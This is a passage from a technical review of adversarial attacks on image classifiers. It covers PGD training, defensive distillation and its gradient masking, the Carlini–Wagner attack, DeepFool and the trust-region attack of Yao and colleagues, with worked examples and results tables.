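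Accuracy still fell when attacks used more computation. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a PGD-trained network scored 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 PGD steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Iterated attacks can also fail. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, describes a residual network that kept 16% accuracy under an iterated attack with momentum at ε = 255/255, which allows the attacker to replace the entire image. The paper's attacks used the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and gradient masking affected every iterated one.

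The networks trained against PGD have nevertheless held up far better than those trained on one-step examples. Gomes tested retrained versions with AutoAttack, a later combination of four attacks. At ε = 8/255, a network trained at that budget had an accuracy of 29.5% under PGD and 27.5% under AutoAttack, so PGD had overestimated its accuracy only slightly.

Training against PGD is slow because every attack step requires another full forward and backward pass. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of PGD training on ImageNet, which took 53 machines, each with one graphics processor. Mądry and colleagues also found that very small networks trained against PGD on MNIST assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify unaltered images.

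Their MNIST network was robust within its budget of ε = 0.3, but accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining with PGD at larger budgets did not succeed. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which cut off pixel values below a threshold. Thresholding works because MNIST digits are almost black and white. Tramèr and colleagues found that only 6% of pixels had values between 0.2 and 0.8, and they obtained similar robustness without adversarial training by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. Both defences weakened when the attacker could make other changes. After a rotation of 20 degrees, an iterated attack at ε = 0.3 reduced accuracy to 65%, and also flipping five random pixels brought it below 50%. The rotated digits lie outside the ℓ∞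 budget, so these results do not affect the 89.3% bound, which applies only to that budget.

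## Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Defensive distillation is meant to harden a classifier without training it on adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. That attack takes many steps, so reliance on a one-step test alone does not explain the mistake. Carlini and Wagner later found adversarial perturbations for every image they tried on distilled networks, and the main change they needed was to the loss.

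### Training at a high temperature

The defence adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T).

An ordinary network has T = 1. A higher temperature pulls the probabilities together. With two classes and logits of 4 and −1, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007 at T = 1, but 0.512 and 0.488 at T = 100. The training procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, on the ordinary labels.
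2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the second network's temperature to 1 and use it as the classifier.

Distillation was originally a method for compressing a large network into a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues kept the network the same size and hoped that distillation would make its function smoother. They reasoned that if the output changed less around each image, an attacker would have to change the image more to fool the network.

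They tested the defence with the Jacobian saliency-map attack. It computes how each output responds to each pixel value, picks the values that most favour a chosen wrong class, sets them to an extreme, and repeats. It measures a perturbation by the number of values changed, and Papernot and colleagues stopped it at 112. They attacked 100 images from each dataset, aiming at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. These are the success rates in per cent:

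| Temperature in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues left FGSM and the L-BFGS search to future work and acknowledged that the defence might be vulnerable to them. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then tested the defence against FGSM on MNIST. With ε = 0.3, FGSM succeeded 88.03% of the time on the undistilled network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at T = 100, so the defence now appeared to work against a one-step attack as well as an iterated one.

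### Why the attacks failed

During training, the softmax divides every logit by the temperature T. The network can cancel this division by making its logits T times larger, and training it to minimise the cross-entropy loss leads it to do so. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an undistilled network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. At test time the softmax no longer divides by T, but the logits are still large, so it gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1.

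The gradient of the cross-entropy loss at T = 1 is

∇ₓL(x, y) = Σ p_k(x) ∇ₓ(f_k(x) − f_y(x)), summed over the rival classes k.

Each rival's direction therefore counts in proportion to that rival's probability. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so with two classes the rival's probability rounds to zero once the margin exceeds about 104. Suppose that distillation at T = 100 turns logits of 4 and −1 into 400 and −100:

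| | Undistilled | Distilled | Distilled, logits divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Rival's probability, exact | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.0067 |
| Rival's probability, 32-bit | 0.0067 | 0 | 0.0067 |

In the middle column, the computed gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image. PGD does no better, because each step also adds zero, and a random start usually moves the search to another point with a zero gradient.

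A targeted attack, which lowers −log p_t for the target class t, can lose its gradient in a slightly different way. The exact gradient of this loss is large when p_t is small, but a program that rounds p_t to zero before taking the logarithm loses the information needed to compute this gradient. Carlini and Wagner found that such rounding stalled the L-BFGS search on distilled networks, and that the search worked again when they divided the logits by T or used a loss based on the logits.

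Papernot and colleagues had taken the tiny gradients as evidence of smoothness. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. But such small gradients do not imply robustness. Multiplying all logits by the same positive constant can shrink the loss gradient by any factor. It never changes which logit is largest, so every adversarial perturbation still works. A distilled network also learns from different labels, so it is not an exact rescaled copy of an ordinary one, and only an experiment could show whether it had gained some real robustness.

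Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the saliency-map attack. The version used against distilled networks differentiated the probabilities, whose gradients vanish. The original version differentiated the logits, but it weighted a change in a very unlikely class's logit as heavily as a change in the leading class's, and larger logits made this problem worse. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before computing and differentiating the probabilities, and slightly simplified the choice of pixels. On a network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached the target class for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network, though they had tuned their modifications to distilled networks.

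Defensive distillation is also vulnerable to transferred examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes how an attacker can evade it by making adversarial examples on a substitute network, even though direct attacks on the distilled network fail.

Rounding does not fully explain why FGSM fails on distilled networks, however. Carlini and Wagner noted that it still failed after division by T, and wrote that they could not explain why.

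### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks instead of repairing an old one. Their ℓ2 attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network choose a target class t. Like the L-BFGS search, it replaces the requirement of an error by a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·h(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

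The constant c now multiplies the loss h instead of the size of the perturbation. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* identifies the choice of loss as the only difference between the two formulations.

**The loss.** Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and chose one based on differences between logits:

h(x′) = max( max_{k≠t} f_k(x′) − f_t(x′), −κ ).

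The inner maximum finds the largest logit among the classes other than the target. With κ = 0, the loss is positive until the target has the largest logit and zero afterwards. Once it reaches zero, only the distance term has a gradient, so the search moves the image back towards the original until the target is about to lose its lead. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's lead grows, so minimising it would change the image more than necessary. A positive confidence parameter κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by κ, which produces a larger perturbation but a more confident misclassification. An untargeted attack instead uses the true class's smallest margin over any other class.

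Logits also make it easier to choose c. The target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, so one value of c can balance the two terms throughout the search. For a loss based on the target's probability, Carlini and Wagner put the average gradient at 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the end.

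**The box constraint.** The attack replaces the perturbed image by a function of a new variable w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel value stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is, and the optimiser can search over w freely. Clipping the image after each step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Clipping inside the loss avoids that problem, but a pixel that goes out of range has a zero gradient and may never return. The three methods gave similar results with the better loss functions.

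Carlini and Wagner minimised the objective with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer. The attack can start from several random points near the original image, no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far, to avoid poor local minima.

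**The penalty constant.** A case with one variable shows what c does. Let the target trail by 1 − δ, so that the objective is

δ² + c·max(1 − δ, 0).

At c = 1, the minimum is at δ = 0.5 and the attack fails. At c = 2, the minimum is at δ = 1, on the boundary, and it stays there for every larger c. A very large c would therefore do no harm if the optimiser always found the global minimum. But the slope at the start is −c, so at c = 100 the distance term has almost no effect on the first steps, and on a network's curved surface those steps can lead to a misclassified input that is farther away than necessary. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best distance for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

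An image file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to these values can undo a very small perturbation. When rounding broke an attack, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again. Their success rates count only valid, rounded images.

Carlini and Wagner also built an attack that minimises the number of changed pixels and one for the ℓ∞ norm. Putting ‖δ‖∞ directly into the objective worked badly because this term penalises only the largest change, so the search can swing back and forth between two pixels. The ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change by the amount it exceeds a limit τ. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues.

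### Results on undistilled and distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner compared their ℓ∞ attack with FGSM and an iterated gradient-sign attack on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. For both gradient-sign attacks, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target class, so a badly chosen ε cannot explain FGSM's failures. The table gives the mean ℓ∞ size of the successful perturbations, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and the success rate in brackets. The target is either a random wrong class or the wrong class that is hardest to reach.

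| Attack and network | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, undistilled | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Iterated gradient sign, undistilled | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, undistilled | 0.16 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, distilled | 0.18 (100%) | 0.25 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) | 0.038 (100%) |

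All the earlier attacks failed on the distilled networks. FGSM looks weak here partly because making a network choose a particular wrong class is harder than making it choose any wrong class. On undistilled networks, when the target was the easiest wrong class, FGSM succeeded on 100% of MNIST images and 99% of CIFAR-10 images, though it needed changes at least 50% larger than the other two attacks.

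The ℓ2 attack also succeeded on every image. For random targets, distillation raised the attack's mean distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds "almost no value". That is fair for MNIST but somewhat harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. Even so, the mean ℓ∞ change on the distilled CIFAR-10 network was only about 6 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

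Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the mean distance from the original images to the adversarial examples found by the ℓ2 attack hardly varied with temperature (the correlation was −0.05). If higher temperatures had made the networks more robust, this distance should have grown.

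Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence by raising their attack's confidence parameter, κ. They made adversarial examples on an undistilled MNIST network. Nearly all transferred to a second undistilled network at κ = 20, and all transferred to a distilled network at κ = 40.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared untargeted attacks on undistilled networks of the same design. FGSM's median perturbation was about 4.4 times as long as the Carlini–Wagner attack's on MNIST (19 times in squared ℓ2 distance) and about 1.8 times as long on CIFAR-10. DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary of a linear approximation, found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and on all three ImageNet networks tested. The Carlini–Wagner attack was run with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap,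 but its distances, like FGSM's, are only upper bounds on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that the original defence masked gradients. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and trains the network to put suspicious inputs in an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, direct and transferred attacks succeeded at comparable rates, which is some evidence against gradient masking. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's could still evade the new defence at some confidence settings.

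### More steps or a better loss

Extra steps did little against distilled networks without a usable gradient. The saliency-map attack was iterative both before and after its repair, but the repair raised its success rate from 0.45% to 96.4%. The L-BFGS search also recovered with a different loss. Fixing the gradient was not always enough, since FGSM still failed after the logits were divided by T.

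On undistilled networks, the extra steps mattered more than the change of loss. Moving from FGSM to the iterated gradient-sign attack raised success on random MNIST targets from 42% to 100%. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the mean ℓ∞ perturbation only from 0.19 to 0.16, and some of that reduction may come from its different optimiser. The comparison of the seven losses isolates the effect of the loss better because it kept the optimiser and number of steps the same. On MNIST, cross-entropy and the logit difference both succeeded on every image, but the logit difference gave ℓ2 distances 17% to 21% shorter for random targets.

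Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tested both changes on undefended networks. Many images that were still classified correctly after FGSM had a loss below 10⁻⁸, because ordinary training can also produce very large margins. They therefore attacked such images again with a cross-entropy loss aimed at the second most likely class, which gives the gradient towards that class a weight close to 1 instead of close to 0. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

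| Network and data | FGSM | FGSM, loss changed | PGD | PGD, loss changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 28.66 | 9.93 | 6.26 | 0.10 |
| Wide residual, SVHN | 49.74 | 45.46 | 4.06 | 3.73 |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 11.32 | 7.44 | 7.94 | 4.10 |
| Wide residual, TinyImageNet | 19.78 | 3.36 | 2.02 | 0.40 |

For every network in the study except VGG-11, one of eight, taking more steps lowered accuracy further than changing the loss did. The comparison slightly favours the changed loss because FGSM got a second attempt at the images it had missed, whereas Lee and Chandrakasan gave the standard PGD attack extra restarts to make up for this. The results still show that a one-step attack on an ordinary network can fail partly because of numerical error.

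The logit difference avoids the exponentials that cause the rounding, but it uses only two logits at a time. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that ignoring the others can weaken an attack. They keep cross-entropy but first divide all the logits by the current gap between the largest two, then multiply by a constant chosen to limit the rounding error. If that constant is 1, as in an earlier version of the method, the rescaled gap is always 1, so with two classes the lower-scoring class has a probability of about 0.27 whether the original gap was 5 or 500. They report that their loss outperforms both ordinary cross-entropy and the logit difference on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

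### The cost of the attack

In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search for c, with 10,000 Adam iterations in each. This adds up to 200,000 iterations, or about 400,000 queries, for one image and one target, compared with two queries for FGSM. Shorter runs lose little, since Adam came within 5% of its final result within 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than the iterated gradient-sign attack. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for testing a defence.

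The attack also requires the user to choose the range of c, the number of search rounds, the number of iterations, Adam's step size and the number of starting points, and a poor choice can make a network look more robust than it is. In *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) considered this sensitivity to tuning a major disadvantage and reported finding perturbations of similar size up to 37 times faster with a method that adjusts its own step length.

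## The trust-region attack of Yao and colleagues

The Carlini–Wagner attack repeats a long optimisation for every trial value of its penalty constant. Yao and colleagues' attack, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019, has no such constant. It moves the image towards a class boundary in short steps and stops at the first wrong label. After each step, it compares the actual change in the margin with the predicted change, and lengthens or shortens the next step accordingly.

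Trust-region methods are general tools for minimising non-convex functions. At each point, they approximate the function by a simpler one, minimise the approximation within a limited radius of the point (the trust region), and then evaluate the real function at the result. They increase the radius if the approximation predicted the change in the function well, and reduce it if the prediction was poor.

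### Choosing the rival class

The attack chooses one rival class k before the first step and aims at that class throughout. For every rival, it divides the margin by the length of the margin's gradient, and it takes the class with the smallest result:

k = argmin m_k(x) / ‖∇ₓm_k(x)‖.

If the margin were linear, this quotient would be the exact distance to the boundary. The ℓ2 distance uses the gradient's ℓ2 norm, while the ℓ∞ distance uses the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Yao and colleagues do not specify the norm in their formula.

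The nearest boundary may not belong to the second most likely class. Suppose that "dog" trails the true class by 1 and "cat" trails by 2, but the gradient has length 2 for "dog" and 10 for "cat". The estimated distances are then 0.5 and 0.2, so the attack targets "cat" although the network ranks "dog" higher. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that the targeted attacks in AutoAttack instead aim at the nine rival classes with the highest confidence, even on datasets with many more classes.

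Estimating every distance takes one forward pass plus one backward pass per logit, for a total of 11 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,001 on ImageNet. Yao and colleagues also ran a harder version of the attack that targets the class with the largest estimated distance. On ImageNet, they limited that search to the network's 100 top-ranked classes.

### The step

Let g be the gradient of the margin at the current point and H its Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives. The predicted change in the margin after a step s is

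q(s) = gᵀs + ½ sᵀHs.

The attack looks for the step that minimises q(s) subject to ‖s‖ ≤ r, where r is the current radius. (One equation in the paper maximises q instead, but the algorithm listing minimises it, which must be right because the margin has to fall.)

The first-order version ignores H, and the best step then has a simple formula in either norm. For ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives gᵀs ≥ −‖g‖₂‖s‖₂ ≥ −r‖g‖₂. The step that reaches this limit is

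s = −r g/‖g‖₂.

For ℓ∞, the reasoning behind FGSM gives a gradient-sign step:

s = −r·sign(g).

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss equals −p·g, where p is the rival's probability. FGSM with ε = r would therefore take the same first step as the trust-region attack, unless p rounds to zero. With more classes, FGSM mixes the directions towards all the rivals, while the trust-region attack follows only one. Any other advantage over FGSM comes from recomputing the gradient at each point and adapting the step length.

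Because the attack uses logits, it also avoids the rounding problem of defensive distillation. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies the margin and its gradient by 100 but doesn't change the chosen class or the step.

After each step, the attack clips the pixels to the valid range. It then checks the label and stops if the label is wrong.

### Adjusting the radius

If the label is still correct, the attack compares the actual change in the margin with the predicted one:

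ratio = (m_k(x_{j+1}) − m_k(x_j)) / q(s).

Both changes are negative when the step has worked, so the ratio is positive. A ratio of 1 means that the prediction was exact, and a negative ratio means that the margin rose. With the typical settings that Yao and colleagues give, the radius changes as follows:

- if the ratio is above 0.9, the attack multiplies r by a factor η greater than 1, up to an upper limit;
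- if the ratio is below 0.5, it divides r by η, down to a lower limit;
- otherwise it keeps r.

The adjustment requires no additional queries. The attack already needs the logits at the new point to check the label, and the same logits give the new margin. Each step therefore takes two queries, as in PGD.

The paper's algorithm listing differs from its prose in two places, apparently by mistake. In the numerator of the ratio, the listing subtracts the new margin from itself, so the result is always zero. When the radius shrinks, the listing takes the smaller of r/η and the lower limit instead of the larger. A program that followed the listing literally would compute a ratio of zero after the first step and immediately reduce the radius to the lower limit or below.

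A textbook trust-region method also rejects bad steps. If a step does not reduce the function enough, the method returns to the previous point and tries again with a smaller radius. The listing has no such rule, so the attack keeps every step, even one that raises the margin.

Ecosyste.ms' page for *adv-lib*, an independent library of attacks, lists the method as a minimum-norm attack for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. However, the method does not directly minimise the total perturbation. The radius limits each step but not the sum of the steps, and the method has no equivalent of the Carlini–Wagner attack's distance term, which pulls the image back towards the original. The perturbation stays small only because the attack moves towards a nearby decision boundary and stops soon after crossing it.

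### The curved example with an adaptive radius

The curved margin from the first section, m(δ) = 1 − 6δ + 6δ², illustrates the rule. With a budget of 1, FGSM steps over the whole adversarial region, which starts at δ ≈ 0.211. The table shows the steps of the first-order trust-region attack with a starting radius of 0.05 and η = 2.

| Start | Radius | Slope | Predicted change | Actual change | Ratio | End | Margin at end |
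|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −6 | −0.300 | −0.285 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.715 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | −5.4 | −0.540 | −0.480 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.235 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | −4.2 | −0.420 | −0.360 | 0.86 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

The first ratio is above 0.9, so the radius doubles. The second is just below 0.9, so the radius stays at 0.10, and the third step produces an error at δ = 0.25. This perturbation is 18% larger than necessary, because the attack checks the label only at the end of each step and stops at the first error. Three more forward passes would remove almost all of the excess by bisecting the interval between 0.15, where the label was correct, and 0.25, where it was wrong. They would test 0.2, 0.225 and 0.2125, the last of which still produces an error.

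The starting radius also matters. With a radius of 1, the first step lands on δ = 1, where the margin is 1 again. The predicted change in the margin was −6 but the actual change is 0, so the radius halves. The attack keeps the step, and the next one leads back from 1 to 0.5, where the margin is −0.5. The attack succeeds because this second step is shorter, whereas PGD with a step size of 1 alternated between 0 and 1 forever. But the perturbation is more than twice the minimum. A method that rejected the first step would have reached the same point from 0 with one fewer gradient computation.

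### DeepFool

DeepFool is the closest relative of the trust-region attack. It also approximates each margin by a linear function, but it has no radius. Instead, it goes all the way to the point where the linear approximation reaches zero. In ℓ2 norm, this step is

s = −m_k(x) g/‖g‖₂²,

which has length m_k(x)/‖g‖₂, the distance the trust-region attack uses to choose its class. DeepFool then recomputes the margins and gradients, picks the nearest boundary again, and repeats until the label changes.

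On the curved margin above, DeepFool does better than the trust-region attack. Its first step leads to δ = 1/6 ≈ 0.167, the second to 0.208 and the third to 0.2113, just short of the boundary. The points approach the boundary from below because this margin always lies above its linear approximation. (Implementations lengthen the perturbation slightly to push it across.)

If the margin bends the other way, the linear approximation overestimates the distance. Take

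m(δ) = 1 − δ − 6δ²,

which reaches zero at δ = 1/3. The slope at 0 is only −1, so DeepFool's first step goes to δ = 1. The label is wrong there and DeepFool stops, with a perturbation three times as large as necessary. The trust-region attack, again starting with a radius of 0.05, moves to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35, only 5% beyond the boundary. Its ratios on the first two steps are 1.30 and 1.375, so the radius doubles both times. The rule lengthens the steps whenever the margin falls faster than predicted, although the prediction was then inaccurate too.

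Yao and colleagues say they limit the step because of this kind of error. They add that when an image has many pixels, the direction can also be wrong, since the shortest path to a curved boundary generally does not follow the gradient at the original image.

### The second-order version

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, every layer is a linear function plus a constant, and so are the logits and the margin, which makes H zero. H is undefined only where some unit's input is exactly zero, and such points make up a negligible part of the input space. Since H is zero almost everywhere for these networks, the first-order version loses nothing by ignoring it.

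A zero Hessian does not make the linear approximation reliable over long distances. The margin

m(δ) = 1 − 6δ + 8·max(δ − 0.25, 0)

has a zero second derivative at δ = 0, so even a quadratic approximation predicts a margin of −5 at δ = 1. The true value is 1, because the slope changes from −6 to 2 at δ = 0.25. No derivative at 0 reveals this kink. The trust-region attack detects it only after stepping across it, when the ratio turns out low.

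Some networks instead use smooth units such as Swish, which multiplies its input by a smooth function of that input with values between 0 and 1. Their Hessian is generally not zero, and including it gives a better approximation. But for a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072², or about 9.4 million, entries. Yao and colleagues therefore use the Lanczos method, which needs only products of the Hessian with chosen vectors. Each product Hv can be computed by differentiating gᵀv with respect to the image, without building H.

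The method starts with g and generates Hg, H²g and so on, making each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. After n rounds, it looks for the best step that combines only these n directions. If the columns of a matrix Q hold the directions, each scaled to length 1, and s = Qy, the problem becomes

minimise ‖g‖₂y₁ + ½ yᵀTy over y, subject to ‖y‖₂ ≤ r.

Here T = QᵀHQ is a small n × n matrix with non-zero entries only on and next to its diagonal. The Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, so the margin may curve downwards in some directions. The quadratic approximation would then have no minimum without the radius. ApXML's *Trust Region Methods* describes another common solver, the Steihaug–Toint conjugate gradient method, which also handles such directions and stops when its search leaves the region.

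On the first curved example, the quadratic approximation is exact, so every ratio is 1 and the radius doubles after every step. Starting from a radius of 0.05, the second-order attack moves to 0.05, then 0.15, then 0.35. It takes as many steps as the first-order attack and ends farther past the boundary, because better predictions made its last step longer.

Yao and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 with two Swish networks, one fully connected and one based on AlexNet. They fixed the radius at 1, so the comparison does not involve the adjustment rule. These are the accuracies in per cent after different numbers of steps:

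| Network | Version | Clean | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | first-order | 62.4 | 47.63 | 33.70 | 22.24 | 8.13 | 0.27 |
| | second-order | 62.4 | 47.84 | 33.37 | 21.49 | 7.39 | 0.20 |
| AlexNet | first-order | 76.6 | 51.51 | 28.17 | 12.45 | 2.61 | 0.46 |
| | second-order | 76.6 | 50.96 | 26.97 | 10.73 | 1.79 | 0.44 |

Using the Hessian improved the attack a little, except on the first step against the fully connected network, where it made the attack slightly worse. The largest gain was 1.7 percentage points, after three steps against AlexNet. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the second-order version takes much more computation, and their main experiments use the first-order one.

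The fall from 51.51% to 0.46% on AlexNet mixes the effect of extra gradients with that of a larger perturbation, because ten steps of radius 1 can add up to a perturbation ten times as large as one step. Isolating the effect of the extra gradients would require comparing ten steps with a single step of the same total length, which this experiment does not do.

### Perturbation sizes on undefended networks

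For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues ran each attack until the network's accuracy was below 0.1%. All the attacks therefore have nearly the same success rate, and Yao and colleagues compare them by perturbation size and time taken. They measure size by the relative perturbation ‖δ‖/‖x‖, the norm of the change divided by the norm of the image. They report its average and what they call the worst case, the largest value needed for any correctly classified test image.

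Yao and colleagues tested two versions of their attack, one that adapts the radius with default settings and one that keeps it at a small value chosen by hand. The next table gives the ℓ2 results as average / worst case, in per cent. The first four networks classify CIFAR-10 images and the others ImageNet images.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Trust region, fixed radius | Trust region, adaptive |
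|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, ReLU | 1.47 / 9.70 | 1.67 / 11.5 | 1.49 / 9.13 | 1.49 / 9.09 |
| Small convolutional, Swish | 1.57 / 8.59 | 1.74 / 11.0 | 1.57 / 9.48 | 1.57 / 9.46 |
| Residual | 0.62 / 3.12 | 0.80 / 5.60 | 0.66 / 3.97 | 0.66 / 3.96 |
| Wide residual | 0.66 / 4.51 | 0.89 / 5.79 | 0.73 / 4.43 | 0.72 / 4.34 |
| AlexNet | 0.31 / 1.8 | 0.20 / 4.1 | 0.17 / 2.5 | 0.18 / 3.3 |
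| VGG-16 | 0.16 / 1.1 | 0.14 / 4.4 | 0.12 / 1.2 | 0.12 / 3.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 / 1.1 | 0.17 / 3.0 | 0.13 / 1.5 | 0.14 / 2.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.20 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 2.5 | 0.12 / 1.3 | 0.13 / 1.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack's average perturbations were no larger than the trust-region attack's. On the two residual networks, the adaptive trust-region attack's average perturbations were 6% to 9% larger than Carlini–Wagner's. On ImageNet, the trust-region attack's average perturbations were 25% to 42% smaller.

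The ImageNet averages are weak evidence that the trust-region attack is stronger than the Carlini–Wagner attack, because the latter did worse on average than even DeepFool. Brendel and colleagues had found the same when they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with default settings. Yao and colleagues used the implementation in Foolbox, an open-source collection of attacks, and poor tuning may have weakened it. Its worst-case perturbations on ImageNet were still much smaller than those of DeepFool and the adaptive trust-region attack.

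Adapting the radius hardly changed the average perturbation, but on ImageNet it made the worst cases larger, most of all on VGG-16, where the largest perturbation rose from 1.2% to 3.8%. The curved examples suggest that this happens because the radius grows after a series of accurate predictions, and a last step of that length can carry the image far beyond the boundary. Yao and colleagues attribute the adaptive version's slightly larger perturbations to the loose default thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5, and note that stricter values would take longer to run.

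Yao and colleagues report in their abstract that a relative perturbation of at most 1.5% is enough to bring ResNet-50 below 0.1% accuracy. That figure is for the version with a hand-tuned radius. The adaptive version, which doesn't need that tuning, has worst-case perturbations of 2.3% in ℓ2 norm and 2.7% in ℓ∞ norm.

For the ℓ∞ norm, Yao and colleagues compared their attack with DeepFool and an iterated version of FGSM, which they label "FGSM". This version adds ε times the sign of the loss gradient at every step. The table has the same format as before and includes no one-step attack.

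| Network | Iterated gradient sign | DeepFool | Trust region, fixed radius | Trust region, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, ReLU | 1.40 / 16.44 | 1.15 / 6.85 | 1.05 / 5.45 | 1.03 / 5.45 |
| Small convolutional, Swish | 1.45 / 14.88 | 1.18 / 6.01 | 1.09 / 4.76 | 1.07 / 4.73 |
| Residual | 0.85 / 4.35 | 0.60 / 3.98 | 0.56 / 3.18 | 0.50 / 3.35 |
| Wide residual | 0.85 / 3.30 | 0.66 / 3.34 | 0.56 / 2.67 | 0.54 / 2.69 |
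| AlexNet | 0.16 / 4.7 | 0.14 / 4.3 | 0.13 / 1.4 | 0.13 / 3.6 |
| VGG-16 | 0.18 / 5.1 | 0.11 / 4.0 | 0.10 / 1.4 | 0.10 / 3.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 / 3.7 | 0.13 / 3.2 | 0.11 / 1.3 | 0.11 / 2.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 / 4.1 | 0.11 / 2.3 | 0.10 / 1.1 | 0.10 / 1.8 |

The iterated gradient-sign attack needed average perturbations 1.2 to 1.8 times as large as the adaptive trust-region attack's. Both attacks take sign steps and recompute the gradient, so the difference must come from the choice of a single rival class and the length of the steps, but the experiment does not separate their effects. DeepFool's average perturbations were only 8% to 22% larger than the trust-region attack's.

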